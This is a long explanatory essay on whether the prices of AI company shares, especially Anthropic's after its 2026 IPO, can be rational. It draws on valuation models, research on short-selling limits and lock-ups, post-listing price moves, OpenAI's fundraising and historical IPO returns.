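Prices can also fall without bad news about profits. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) models a new technology that starts out small. If it fails early, only a few companies suffer, and investors who own many others lose little. If it does well, the whole economy may adopt it, and a disappointment would then hurt nearly every company at once. Investors can no longer spread the risk, so they want a higher return, which lowers the price they will pay for shares.

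In the constant-growth formula, if the growth rate g is 5% and the discount rate r rises from 8% to 10%, the multiple falls from 33 to 20. Shareholders then lose 40% even though the technology has succeeded. In a 2007 draft, Pástor and Veronesi described such bubbles as "observable ex post but unpredictable ex ante". In hindsight, the pattern appears only in technologies that the economy adopted, and nobody knew beforehand which ones those would be.

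Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) applied these papers to AI and concluded that price-to-earnings and similar ratios will fall as AI's economic importance becomes clearer. These ratios can fall without share prices falling. Between May and its IPO, Anthropic's valuation rose while its multiple of run-rate revenue fell slightly.

*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited* (Gutierrez and Ready, 2026) challenges the 2009 explanation. It reran the model and found that prices rise and then fall only if the economy must decide on a date fixed in advance whether to adopt the technology. As that date approaches, a little good news can change the expected decision from rejection to adoption, and risk jumps. When the economy can adopt at any time, risk builds gradually, and rising expected profits outweigh it. In that case, with the original paper's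 main settings, share prices climb throughout the revolution.

The 2009 model also implies that share prices should start falling while profits are still improving. In the dot-com crash, Gutierrez and Ready found that profits fell along with prices, which fits the 2006 paper better. For AI shares, they found that profits and prices rose together up to December 2025. They think growing economy-wide risk is unlikely to be the cause if AI shares crash.

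### Shares as options

Shareholders can lose no more than they paid, however badly the company does. This makes a share somewhat like an option, which lets its owner gain from a rise without bearing the full loss from a fall. *Rational Pricing of Internet Companies* (Schwartz and Moon, 2000) uses this idea to value Amazon at the end of 1999.

In 100,000 simulated futures, Amazon's revenue growth started at 11% a quarter and drifted towards 1.5%, with random changes along the way. If its cash ran out, the company went bankrupt and was worth nothing. This happened in 27.9% of the simulations, but the company's average value across all of them was still about $5.5 billion. Making growth 10% more variable raised the bankruptcy rate to 29.6% but also raised the average value by 15%. The extra failures lowered the average only slightly because a bankrupt company is worth zero however badly it fails,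 while a successful company's value has no upper limit.

The method did not justify Amazon's price. After subtracting the claims of lenders and staff, Schwartz and Moon valued each share at $12.42, when the market price was about $76. They could match the market price by doubling the assumed variability of growth, but this produced unrealistic revenue, and price swings almost twice as large as the real ones. They could also match it by raising the assumed pre-tax profit margin from 6% to 30%. A change of one percentage point in that margin altered the company's value by about a fifth.

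Anthropic's shareholders have a similar option, and its suppliers bear part of the cost. If revenue collapsed, suppliers and lenders could not collect the unpaid part of the company's firm commitments from shareholders. But large fixed payments make it more likely that the company runs out of cash before it succeeds, which would leave the option worthless.

### A fair price with a probable loss

During the dot-com boom, the consulting firm McKinsey recommended valuing internet companies by giving each possible outcome a probability, using Amazon as its example in *Valuing dot Coms*. The same approach works for a hypothetical AI company. An investor who buys $100 of shares and wants 10% a year needs a probability-weighted average of $259 after ten years.

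| Outcome after ten years | Chance | $100 of shares becomes | Chance × result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models become a cheap commodity | 55% | $20 | $11 |
| The company is large and profitable | 30% | $300 | $90 |
| The company dominates a huge market | 15% | $1,050 | $158 |
| Average | | | $259 |

The price is fair, although the most likely outcome is a loss of 80%. Neither that loss nor a tenfold gain would show whether the investor overpaid, because only one of the three outcomes will occur, and one outcome isn't enough to check the probabilities.

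The fair price is very sensitive to those probabilities. If the chance of the best outcome falls from 15% to 10%, and the chance of the worst rises by the same amount, the fair price is $80. If the chance of the best outcome falls to 5%, again with the worst becoming more likely, it is $60. For an event with no close precedent, there is hardly enough evidence to tell whether the chance is 5%, 10% or 15%.

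The best outcome also has to be possible. For $100 invested at the offer price to become $1,050, Anthropic's value would have to grow from $1.55 trillion to $16 trillion, more than three times Nvidia's recent value. At 25 times earnings and a 25% net margin, that would require $2.6 trillion of revenue, even if Anthropic issued no new shares. Damodaran's most optimistic case for 2036 was revenue of $1.5 trillion. If revenue can go no higher than that, the best outcome turns $100 into about $600, and it needs a 26% chance of happening for the price to be fair.

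### Can the argument excuse any price?

In the constant-growth formula, uncertainty about growth can justify a high price, because the price-to-dividend multiple rises without limit as the growth rate approaches the return investors require. Faster growth therefore raises the multiple more than equally slower growth lowers it. Pástor and Veronesi illustrate this with a share priced at 50 times its dividend, whose buyers require a return of 20% a year. If growth is known, it must be 18% a year to justify that price. If growth is uncertain, with all rates in a range equally likely and a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, an average of 13.06% is enough.

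But the fastest growth in that range is 19.99% a year for ever, almost the return that buyers want. The top tenth of the range accounts for about two-thirds of the price. No company can sustain that growth, so the example mostly shows how much of a price can depend on outcomes that will never happen. The full model is more conservative because it assumes that competition eventually ends the high profits.

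Small changes in g matter even at ordinary growth rates. If the formula gave a multiple of 25 for Anthropic's shares at $83, with r at 10%, g would have to rise only from 6% to 7.2% to justify the early-December price of $120. This makes large price swings easier to defend as rational. It also means an analyst can defend either price by changing g by an amount too small for anyone to measure.

Uncertainty therefore explains a price only if other evidence could contradict that price, as Schwartz and Moon's test contradicted Amazon's. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) takes a similar approach to AI shares. A price above a model's estimate doesn't prove a bubble, because the model may leave out valuable opportunities for growth. The case for a bubble is stronger if the gap persists and widens while prices rise explosively, investors are extremely optimistic and companies earn little from their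 products. The last sign fits OpenAI, whose losses exceed its revenue, much better than it fits Anthropic.

Another check is to add up the prices of all the competitors. Suppose five AI companies compete, and exactly one will end up worth $5 trillion in today's money while the others are worth nothing. If their chances are equal, each is worth $1 trillion. If each company's shareholders think it has a one-in-three chance, the five together cost $8.3 trillion. Any one of those prices can be defended on its own, but their total can't be right because it exceeds $5 trillion. In reality, several companies may succeed, and together they may create a larger market than anyone expects. Still, a buyer who uses a small chance of dominance to justify Anthropic's price has to account for the chances that OpenAI, Google and other competitors will dominate instead.

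### What powerful AI would do to the return buyers want

Investors who raise their growth forecasts because AI may transform the economy also have to consider how it would change the discount rate, r. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argued that expecting either explosive growth or human extinction should raise real (after-inflation) interest rates. People who expect to be much richer, or to die soon, have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them higher rates. If r and the growth rate, g, both rise by two percentage points, the multiple stays the same.

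So far, bond markets have mostly moved the other way. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) studied US government bonds around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. It used bonds because their payments are fixed, whereas a share price can change with either the profits investors expect or the return they want. Long-term yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner.

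It is unclear what the falls mean. In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, they mean that investors became less optimistic about economic growth or less worried about an extreme outcome. But the gains from AI may instead go to wealthy people who save most of their income and buy bonds with it. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Kung and Paron, proposed another possibility, that investors expect AI to improve the government's finances and make its debt safer.

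Lower bond yields wouldn't necessarily help shareholders. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, built a model in which AI raises economic growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the equity premium rises from 6% to more than 20%. If a company's dividends grew at 11% a year and investors required a 20% annual return, they would pay only about 11 times next year's dividend.

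A high price for AI shares could be rational if people buy them as insurance. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models a sudden advance in AI that makes the economy 50% larger but halves the typical household's share of it, leaving the household 25% poorer. AI companies' dividends grow at the same time, and households will pay extra for shares that do well when their own income falls. In the model, if such an advance has a 1% chance of happening each year, AI shares are worth 26.5 times their dividends and other shares 13.3 times. At a 0.1% chance, the multiples are 10.4 and 9.8.

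Chen, who works at the US Federal Reserve Board, supplied an outline and had AI agents produce most of the paper. The idea is reasonable, but it supports the price of AI shares as a group more than the price of any one company, because shares in a company that loses to its rivals provide no insurance. The extra value also exists because households can't buy the stakes that founders and private investors hold, so it should shrink as more AI companies go public.

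### Would the gains reach shareholders?

In the three-outcome example, the best outcome has only a 15% chance but supplies 61% of the average result, so anything that stops shareholders from collecting in that case would sharply lower today's price. If the government took half of their payoff in the best outcome and nothing in the others, the fair price would fall from $100 to $69.

Such a tax is plausible. If AI made a few companies enormously rich while many people lost their jobs, voters would probably demand a share of the gains. In Chen's model, taxing the owners of AI to support households lowers the price of AI shares, because households then need less insurance. Kung and Paron's explanation of bond yields depends on AI improving the government's finances, which higher taxes on AI profits could do. Governments could also limit what the most powerful models may do, or take control of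 them for security reasons.

Competition between equally powerful models could pass the gains to customers without any government action. In *Winners and Losers*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and Stoffman (2013) modelled an economy in which innovation benefits some people much more than others. Shareholders in established companies can lose even when the economy as a whole gains.

Andrews and Farboodi noted that a payment is worth nothing to today's investors if it arrives after human extinction or in a world where everyone already has all they want. An investor who counts on enormous profits should therefore give little weight to profits in those futures. In Chen's model, the multiple for AI shares falls from 26.5 to 20.5 if a fifth of the sudden advances end in extinction.

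Company charters can also limit shareholders' gains. When OpenAI first took money from outside investors in 2019, it capped their returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its nonprofit parent. It dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. A similar cap would hardly matter to buyers in Anthropic's IPO, because 100 times its offer valuation is more than the world economy produces in a year.

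Anthropic has no such cap, but its public shareholders have little control. The trust elects most of the directors, and the seven co-founders' company owns a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. The special shares held by the trust and the founders' company carry no right to profits, so public shareholders have a full claim on any dividends, but they can't make Anthropic pay them.

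The directors' duty to weigh interests other than shareholders' would matter most after a great success. While Anthropic needs investors' money, it has good reason to treat them well. That reason would weaken if it built extremely powerful AI and no longer needed outside money. The directors could then charge less, hold back a profitable model or give away some of the gains, and their duty to weigh other interests would make such a decision hard to challenge. The founders would lose money too, because they own ordinary shares, but the trustees would not.

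## Can an IPO price stand above what the company is worth?

Uncertainty can make a high price rational, but only if the price reflects what investors as a group expect, and in the weeks after an IPO it may not. Only a small part of the company is for sale, most existing owners have agreed not to sell yet, and people who think the shares are too expensive have few ways to act on that opinion. The most optimistic buyers may then set the price, and it can stay too high until more shares reach the market.

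### Why optimists can set the price

The economist Edward Miller argued in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Divergence of Opinion* (1977) that pessimists have almost no influence on a share's price if few shares are available to borrow. An investor who thinks a share is overpriced can decline to buy it, but to push the price down, they have to sell short. That means borrowing a share from an owner, selling it, and buying one back later to return. Short sellers profit if the price falls in the meantime.

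Suppose 1,000 investors can each afford one share, and their estimates of its value are spread evenly from $40 to $120. If the company has 500 shares, the more optimistic half of the investors will own them, and the price will be $80, the average estimate. If only 100 shares are for sale, the price will be $112, because 100 investors are willing to pay at least that much. In general, without short selling,

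price = average estimate + s × (1 − 2q)

where s is half the width of the range of estimates (here $40) and q is the fraction of investors needed to hold all the shares. When q is small, more disagreement means a higher price. If the company then publishes results that narrow the estimates to between $70 and $90, the price of the 100 shares falls from $112 to $88, even though the average estimate is still $80. Miller thought new issues were a natural case, since opinions differ most about companies with a short record.

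If every investor in the example could also sell one share short, the price would be $76. At that price 550 people would buy and 450 would sell short, so the buyers would hold the 100 original shares and the 450 borrowed ones.

Investors who know that pessimists' views are missing from the price should lower their own estimates. *Constraints on Short-Selling and Asset Price Adjustment to Private Information* (Diamond and Verrecchia, 1987) showed that if everyone makes this correction, prices aren't too high on average, although bad news takes longer to affect them. Miller's argument therefore holds only if many buyers don't make the correction.

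A price can even exceed what every investor thinks the share is worth, as Harrison and Kreps (1978) showed in *Speculative Investor Behavior in a Stock Market with Heterogeneous Expectations*. In the example below, two investors agree that good and bad news are equally likely next year but disagree about how much the news will matter.

| News next year | Value to investor A | Value to investor B | Best resale price |
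|---|---|---|---|
| Good | $120 | $90 | $120 |
| Bad | $40 | $70 | $70 |
| Average | $80 | $80 | $95 |

Neither investor would pay more than $80 to hold the share for good, but either would pay up to $95 today (ignoring interest) because they could sell it to the other if the other turned out to be more optimistic. The extra $15 is a bubble in the strict sense, since buyers pay it only because they hope to resell.

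### Palm and 3Com

Overpricing is usually impossible to prove, because nobody knows a share's true value. *Can the Market Add and Subtract?* (Lamont and Thaler, 2003) describes an exception. On 2 March 2000 the network-equipment company 3Com sold about 5% of Palm, its handheld-computer subsidiary, in an IPO. 3Com planned to give the other 95% to its own shareholders later that year, at about 1.525 Palm shares for each 3Com share.

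A 3Com share therefore had to be worth at least as much as 1.525 Palm shares, since its owner would also keep a stake in 3Com's other businesses. Palm went public at $38 a share and closed its first day at $95.06. 3Com closed that day at $81.81.

| Per 3Com share | |
|---|---|
| Market price | $81.81 |
| Palm shares to come, 1.525 × $95.06 | $144.97 |
| Implied value of everything else 3Com owned | −$63.16 |

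The rest of 3Com had an implied total value of about −$22 billion. Its true value could not have been negative, because it was a working business with roughly $10 of cash per share and shareholders can't lose more than they paid.

An investor could in principle have bought one 3Com share and sold 1.525 Palm shares short, receiving $63 up front and a stake in the rest of 3Com, which was profitable. But 3Com held nearly all of the Palm shares, and the few held by the public were hard and expensive to borrow. As more became available to borrow, the number of Palm shares sold short rose to almost one and a half times the number sold in the IPO, which is possible because a share can be lent again after it has been sold. The implied value of the rest of 3Com stayed negative for about two months.

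The discrepancy lasted even though newspapers reported it the day after the IPO, because some people were willing to pay more for Palm than it cost to buy the same shares through 3Com, and too few others could bet against the stock.

Anthropic's price can't be tested this way. Amazon and Google own large stakes, but neither has promised to give its shareholders a fixed number of Anthropic shares, and both have other businesses worth far more than the stakes. Palm's IPO shows that an IPO price can be badly wrong, but it doesn't show that any other IPO price is wrong.

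### What happened when lock-ups ended

Insiders often want to sell after an IPO, but a lock-up usually bars them for a set period, traditionally 180 days. When it ends, the supply of shares can jump. In *DotCom Mania* (2003), Ofek and Richardson used these jumps to test Miller's argument on internet companies. Internet shares rose more than 1,000% in the two years to February 2000 and lost the whole gain by the end of that year. Ofek and Richardson found that these shares were harder to sell short than others, and that after lock-ups expired, they trailed their benchmark by as much as 33% over the following months. They linked the crash to the unprecedented number of lock-ups that ended around that time.

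Ordinary lock-up expiries matter much less. *The Expiration of IPO Share Lockups* (Field and Hanka, 2001) examined 1,948 of them and found that share prices fell 1.5% more than expected over three days, while trading volume rose permanently by 40%. Even a small fall is surprising, because investors know the date in advance and could sell beforehand.

The 33% figure is harder to interpret because many of the lock-ups ended just as the sector was collapsing. The new supply may have caused the fall or merely coincided with it. *Options and the Bubble* (Battalio and Schultz, 2006) also disputed that short selling was hard. An investor can imitate a short sale by buying and selling options, and the paper found that this was cheap at the peak of the boom and that option prices were almost always consistent with share prices. If this is right, pessimists could have bet against most internet companies,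 with Palm an exception, but chose not to, perhaps because a short seller who is right too early can be ruined before the price falls.

### How much of each company was for sale?

None of the four companies that listed in 2026 sold more than about a tenth of its shares.

| Company | Portion of outstanding shares sold in the IPO |
|---|---|
| SpaceX | about 4% |
| Anthropic | about 8% |
| Zhipu | about 8% |
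| MiniMax | about 10% |

In Hong Kong, the float was smaller than the table suggests because cornerstone investors bought more than half of each offering. These investors get a guaranteed allocation in return for agreeing not to sell, usually for six months. Retail investors ordered more than a thousand times the shares initially set aside for them. That exaggerates their demand, because people order far more than they want when they expect to receive a tiny fraction of their order. Still, many disappointed buyers must have been left competing for very few shares.

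SpaceX had the smallest float, but it is unclear how much this raised its price. Investors can own the stock without being optimistic about AI, and some presumably bought it for Starlink.

Anthropic's lock-up is unusually gradual. In August, The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported that the company was working on a plan to let existing shareholders sell in the offering, and was considering longer lock-ups than usual. Existing shareholders sold only about $1.9 billion of shares in the IPO, or 2% of the total, but staff and other insiders, apart from the founders, could sell up to 315 million more shares on the first day of trading. The investor Michael Kramer listed the later dates in MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

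| Date | Shares that become eligible for sale | Running total | As a share of the 13.4 billion outstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | 1.13 billion | 1.13 billion | 8% |
| First day of trading | up to 315 million | 1.44 billion | 11% |
| 15 December | up to 303 million | 1.75 billion | 13% |
| 5 January | 303 million | 2.05 billion | 15% |
| 19 January | 353 million | 2.40 billion | 18% |
| 2 February | 353 million | 2.75 billion | 21% |
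| Two trading days after full-year results | 1.7 billion | about 4.5 billion | 33% |

More shares become free to sell after each set of quarterly results for about a year. The lock-ups cover 15.5 billion shares, more than the number outstanding, because they include shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued.

At $120 a share, the roughly 1.6 billion insider shares released by 2 February would be worth about $195 billion, more than twice what Anthropic raised in its IPO. Many holders won't sell, but an employee whose savings are nearly all in Anthropic shares has good reason to sell some, even if they expect the price to rise.

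Kramer argued that this supply could drag the price down for months. But a gradual release should make Miller's problem less severe than it was in 2000, because it avoids one enormous expiry and each batch gives short sellers more shares to borrow. It also gives outsiders an early sign of what insiders think the company is worth, once the insiders' sales become known.

### Funds that have to buy

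An index fund buys the shares in its index whether or not they are expensive. If it has to buy while the float is small, it adds to the optimists' demand.

New companies used to wait months to join the main indexes. Some index providers relaxed their rules before SpaceX's IPO, and a company can now join the Nasdaq-100 after 15 trading days, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026). SpaceX joined under the new rule, and Anthropic will follow on 21 December. Funds and other products with more than $800 billion of assets track the Nasdaq-100. Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026) reports market estimates that these funds and products will buy about $6 billion of Anthropic shares, mostly through one fund, Invesco QQQ.

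The index funds' $6 billion of demand is small for a company this size. At $121 a share, it buys about 50 million shares, or 4% of those sold in the IPO. The lock-up release six days before the funds buy covers up to 303 million shares, worth about $37 billion. If a sixth of those are offered for sale, they will meet all of the funds' demand. Traders also know the date the funds will buy, and some will have bought early to sell to them.

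The rule change matters more when the float is very small, as SpaceX's was, or when several indexes add a company at once. Under it, people saving for retirement through an index fund also own these companies within weeks of the IPO, when outsiders know least about them.

### The shares after listing

Anthropic's price has moved by more than half in its first eleven trading days.

| Date | Price | Compared with the $83 offer |
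|---|---|---|
| 19 November, open | $111.50 | +34% |
| 19 November, high | $115.10 | +39% |
| 19 November, close | just over $97 | +17% |
| 20 November, close | $88.30 | +6% |
| 23 November, close | $87.64 | +6% |
| 24 November, during trading | $76.42 | −8% |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | +28% |
| 3 December, close | $121.04 | +46% |
| 4 December | about $120 | +45% |

The opening trade briefly valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). That figure must be fully diluted, because the outstanding shares alone were worth about $1.5 trillion. If Anthropic and the selling shareholders had sold at the first day's closing price instead of the $83 offer price, they would have raised about $16 billion more. That gain went to the investors who bought at the offer price, though only those who sold quickly kept it through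 the following week.

Some of the early fall had little to do with Anthropic. On its first day of trading, US share indexes dropped to seven-month lows over worries about AI (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above their IPO price*). A day later, the S&P 500 and the Dow joined the Nasdaq in a correction, a fall of at least 10% from a recent high (Venema, 2026, *Nasdaq Dives 1,261 Points as Anthropic, AI Stocks Sink*). The yield on ten-year US government bonds had also passed 5% in mid-November, and higher yields make distant profits worth less today.

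Anthropic's stock moved much further than the market on three days in late November. On 24 November it was down almost 13% when the Nasdaq-100 was down about 2% (Duprey, *Anthropic Just Wiped Out Nearly $500 Billion in Market Value*, 2026). It rose 11% on 27 November, when the Nasdaq Composite gained 2.3% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday*, 2026). On 30 November it rose nearly 16%, when the Composite gained 1.45% (TMTPost, *美股收评：三大指数集体收涨，Anthropic涨近16%*).

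Between the low on 24 November and the close on 3 December, the value of Anthropic's outstanding shares rose by about $600 billion. The company's next full accounts weren't due until after the end of the year, so buyers were mostly reacting to the same revenue and costs. An investor who took the fall below $83 as proof that Anthropic had overcharged would have had to conclude the opposite nine days later. The rise doesn't prove that either price was irrational, since a change in long-run growth too small to measure can justify a difference of this size, but it does mean that neither price is a reliable estimate of the company's value.

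Underwriters can sell more shares in an IPO than the company issues at first. They then either buy the extra shares in the market, which supports a falling price, or get them from the company at the offer price. Anthropic's underwriters had taken all 147 million extra shares from the company by 20 November, so they had none left to buy in the market to soften the fall when the price dropped below $83.

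The fall from $111.50 to $76.42 looks like what Miller would predict, with eager buyers setting the first price and insiders' shares then adding to supply. About 857 million shares changed hands on the first day, equal to three-quarters of the IPO, but traders may have sold the same share several times, and nobody outside the company knows how much staff sold. The rebound fits less well, because the float was no smaller in December than in late November and more supply was only days away. Either the optimists became more numerous, or the average opinion improved. The release on 15 December will be a better test if the price falls by more than a few percent. A typical lock-up effect of 1.5% would be impossible to distinguish from the usual daily moves in Anthropic's shares.

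The first trading days of the Chinese companies Zhipu and MiniMax show how little revenue explains early prices. They listed a day apart in January with almost the same revenue, each priced at about 100 times sales. Zhipu's shares closed their first day up 13%, at HK$131.50. MiniMax's closed up 109%, at HK$345, which took its multiple above 200. Investors may have been right to prefer MiniMax, which has more customers outside China and was losing less per dollar of revenue, but the underwriters already knew this when they priced the shares.

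SpaceX's share price has become a less clear measure of what investors think of AI. The shares rose more than 3% on 30 November on reports that SpaceX was close to a merger with the carmaker Tesla, which could be completed by early 2027. If the merger goes ahead with a fixed exchange ratio between the two companies' shares, their prices will move together however Grok performs.

### The price OpenAI couldn't get

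Newly listed shares are hard to sell short, and outsiders can't short a private company's shares at all, so Miller's argument applies even more strongly to private funding rounds. If a company can't find enough buyers at a given valuation, even the optimists think it is too high.

OpenAI seems to have reached the limit of what investors would pay in autumn 2026. In June it was considering delaying its IPO until 2027, and Sam Altman had reportedly rejected an earlier IPO at a lower price because he wanted a $1 trillion valuation (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*). By September OpenAI was seeking $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It then cut this to no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion because investors were less interested than it expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising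 Continues* (2026), which gave no source. At the start of December, it still hadn't completed the smaller round.

In November, however, Altman said that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply. Both can be true, because there may be plenty of demand for AI shares in general but not for $30 billion of OpenAI's at a $1.4 trillion valuation, especially once investors could buy Anthropic's on an exchange and sell them the same day. In the formula above, raising more money means a higher q, so the company has to persuade less enthusiastic investors, who will pay less per share.

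The most likely reason for their reluctance is revenue. OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below its fourth-quarter target, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Even so, $1.25 trillion is more than the $1 trillion Altman was reportedly holding out for in June. Investors' reluctance shows that they had a limit, but it was still 25 times run-rate revenue for a company whose losses exceed its revenue.

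People can bet against OpenAI indirectly by short-selling shares of SoftBank, the Japanese investment company, which expected to own about $65 billion of OpenAI by October. SoftBank's shares fell as much as 13% after the June report of a delay. On 4 December they went from a 15% gain to a 7% loss, partly because of the report on OpenAI's revenue, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). These swings suggest that investors keep changing their minds about OpenAI's value while its official valuation stays the same for months.

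### Is it a bubble?

Owen Lamont, who wrote the Palm paper with Thaler and later became a fund manager at Acadian Asset Management, looks for four signs of a bubble: prices are high compared with fundamentals, many people think prices are too high but will rise further, companies and insiders are selling shares, and many new investors are entering the market. Each sign has explanations other than a bubble, so the four are stronger evidence together.

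In late 2025 Lamont thought that US shares were not in a bubble, mainly because companies were buying back far more shares than they issued. Executives know their businesses well, so if they think their shares are overpriced, their companies should be selling.

AI companies have since begun selling shares on a very large scale. SpaceX and Anthropic together raised about $195 billion from their listings and Anthropic's private sale, and Anthropic's insiders can sell more shares every few weeks. But that is only about a fifth of the roughly $1 trillion that large US companies spent on buybacks in 2025, so whether this sign is present depends on whether we look at AI companies or the whole market. A company can also sell shares because it needs the money. Anthropic has large compute bills, so it would have had reason to raise cash even at a fair price.

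The evidence on the other signs is mixed. Prices are high compared with current revenue and profit. David Merkel's view that Anthropic could get $2 trillion but might not keep it illustrates the belief that an expensive share can still rise, but he is only one investor. New money rushed into the Hong Kong offerings in January, but by the end of the year investors were pulling back from much of the sector. An index of chip companies lost 11.7% in November. On 4 December Nvidia fell nearly 8%, and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, fell 12%. Anthropic's gains over the same weeks suggest that investors were choosing between AI companies instead of buying all of them, which is less typical of a mania.

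Officials have mostly warned about what a crash would do, without predicting one. In December 2025 the Bank of England judged that US share prices were close to their most stretched since the dot-com boom, and worried that AI companies' growing debts would spread losses to lenders. The same month, the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, noted that gold and US shares were rising explosively together for the first time in at least 50 years. In January 2026 the International Monetary Fund estimated that even a moderate fall in AI shares, along with tighter credit, could take 0.4 percentage points off global growth. In October Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Dario Amodei that Anthropic's IPO could bring volatility and risk into the financial system.

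Such warnings are a poor guide to when prices will fall. In a December 1996 speech, Alan Greenspan, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, asked whether "irrational exuberance" had pushed share prices too high. The Nasdaq index nearly quadrupled before it peaked in March 2000. It later fell below its 1996 level, so Greenspan's worry was reasonable, but an investor who sold short on the day of the speech would have had to withstand more than three years of losses.

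Those who deny that there is a bubble usually point to profits. Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, said in October 2025 that the leading AI companies differed from those of the dot-com era because they had earnings. *Why We Are Not in a Bubble… Yet* (2025), by strategists at Goldman Sachs, argued that profit growth had driven most of the rise in technology shares and that the largest companies had strong finances. This argument is good for Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet, the companies Powell and the strategists mostly had in mind, but weaker for the frontier companies that have gone public since. Anthropic roughly breaks even, and OpenAI, Zhipu and MiniMax were all losing more than a dollar for each dollar of revenue at last count. The established companies' profits also depend partly on what these newer ones spend on chips and computing, so if investors stopped funding the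 newer companies' losses, some of those profits would disappear too.

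## What happened to investors in earlier technology booms?

Since 1980, investors who bought newly listed US shares at the close of the first trading day have earned an average of 19% over the next three years, about half as much as the market. Jay Ritter, an emeritus finance professor at the University of Florida, calculated this from 9,181 IPOs in *Initial Public Offerings* (2026). He also sorted the companies by their annual sales before listing, in 2024 dollars.

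| Group | IPOs | First-day rise | Next three years | Compared with the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales under $100 million | 5,168 | 23% | 6% | −34 points |
| Sales over $100 million | 4,013 | 13% | 37% | −3 points |
| Sales over $1 billion | 835 | 10% | 32% | −2 points |
| Sales over $100 million, loss-making | 1,011 | 19% | 27% | −2 points |
| Technology, sales over $100 million, outside 1999–2000 | 963 | 20% | 53% | +14 points |

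Small companies account for most of the shortfall against the market. Anthropic and SpaceX are large, and large companies have roughly kept up with the market. Large technology companies that listed outside the dot-com years of 1999 and 2000 have beaten it.

Analysts disagree about whether losses matter. HB Wealth's *Can SpaceX Break the Post Pandemic IPO Curse?* (2026) argued that profitability is a bigger factor than size, and that losses would hurt the year's giant listings. Ritter told Fortune (2026) that sales predict success much better than profit. His table mostly supports him, because large loss-making companies did about as well against the market as large profitable ones. But when he compared each group with older companies of similar size and book value, the loss-making group did about 11 points worse than the profitable one.

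A few very large gains also pull up the average IPO return. Novel Investor's *The Hype and Hot Air Around IPOs*, which used Ritter's data from 1975 on, found that 60% of IPOs bought at the first close had lost money after three years.

Recent IPO buyers have done worse than the long-run average. HB Wealth found that shares of the 475 companies that listed between 2021 and 2024 fell by an average of 38% in their first year. Most of these companies listed in 2021, near a market peak. Large and famous companies were no safer in those years. About three-quarters of the 50 most highly valued IPOs of the past five years had trailed the S&P 500 by May 2026, even for investors who paid the offer price, according to a Reuters analysis in DealStreetAsia's *SpaceX debut draws a crowd*.

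One reason for the poor returns is that companies choose when to list. Swedroe's *Gaming the IPO Window* describes an April 2026 study in which Horstman, Li and Zhong estimated how overvalued each private company's listed competitors were. When competitors looked overvalued, private companies went public almost two years sooner, and their shares then did 20% worse than expected over five years.

### IPOs at more than 40 times sales

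Among companies with over $100 million in sales, those valued highest relative to sales did worst, but two summaries of Ritter's data give very different figures. Carson Group's *The Summer of Mega-IPOs* reports that companies valued at more than 40 times sales lost 45% over three years and trailed the market by 58.5 percentage points. Currency's *Mind the expectation gap* (2026) reports that they trailed it by 15.4%.

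Carson Group and Currency seem to have used different share prices to decide which companies were expensive. Carson Group's expensive companies rose 94% on their first day, which suggests that it used the first closing price. A company that listed at 25 times sales and doubled that day would then count as expensive. Currency's group rose 35% and contained only 14 of 4,110 companies, so Currency probably used the offer price. Twelve of those 14 trailed the market. Most people can't buy at the offer price, so Carson Group's figure is closer to what they would have earned.

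SpaceX listed at 95 times sales, far above the threshold. Anthropic was just below it, valued at 31 times trailing revenue at the offer price and about 37 times at the first close. These figures count only outstanding shares, as Ritter's do. Including promised shares raises Anthropic's multiple at the offer price to about 44. Ritter warns that leaving out such shares makes some companies, including Facebook, look cheaper than they were.

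Anthropic's multiple at the offer price was almost the same as the median for technology IPOs in 2000, which was 32. The median for all years since 1980 is about 6. But the typical technology company that went public in 2000 had annual sales of $12 million, and Anthropic had nearly 3,000 times as much.

In May 2026, Ritter said of the AI listings that companies with very high price-to-sales ratios always have a compelling story, but "stuff could go wrong". In August he told Charles Schwab's *Are Initial Public Offerings (IPOs) Worth It?* (2026) that companies above 40 times sales "must get a lot of things right to justify their lofty valuations". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Top IPO Expert* (2026) reported his prediction that SpaceX would easily beat the underpricing records of Visa and Alibaba. SpaceX's first-day gain of 19% was ordinary, but Ritter was right in dollar terms, because 19% of the $75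 billion offering is about $14 billion more that SpaceX could have raised.

### How often does a sharp rise end in a crash?

The economist Eugene Fama, who won a Nobel prize for his work on asset prices, doubts that anyone can identify a bubble before it bursts. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2019) tested this on US industries. It found 40 cases since 1928 in which an industry's shares had at least doubled in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. In 21 of them, the shares then fell by 40% or more within a two-year period.

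| Rise over two years, beyond the market's | Chance of a crash in the next two years |
|---|---|
| 50% | 20% |
| 100% | 53% |
| 150% | 80% |

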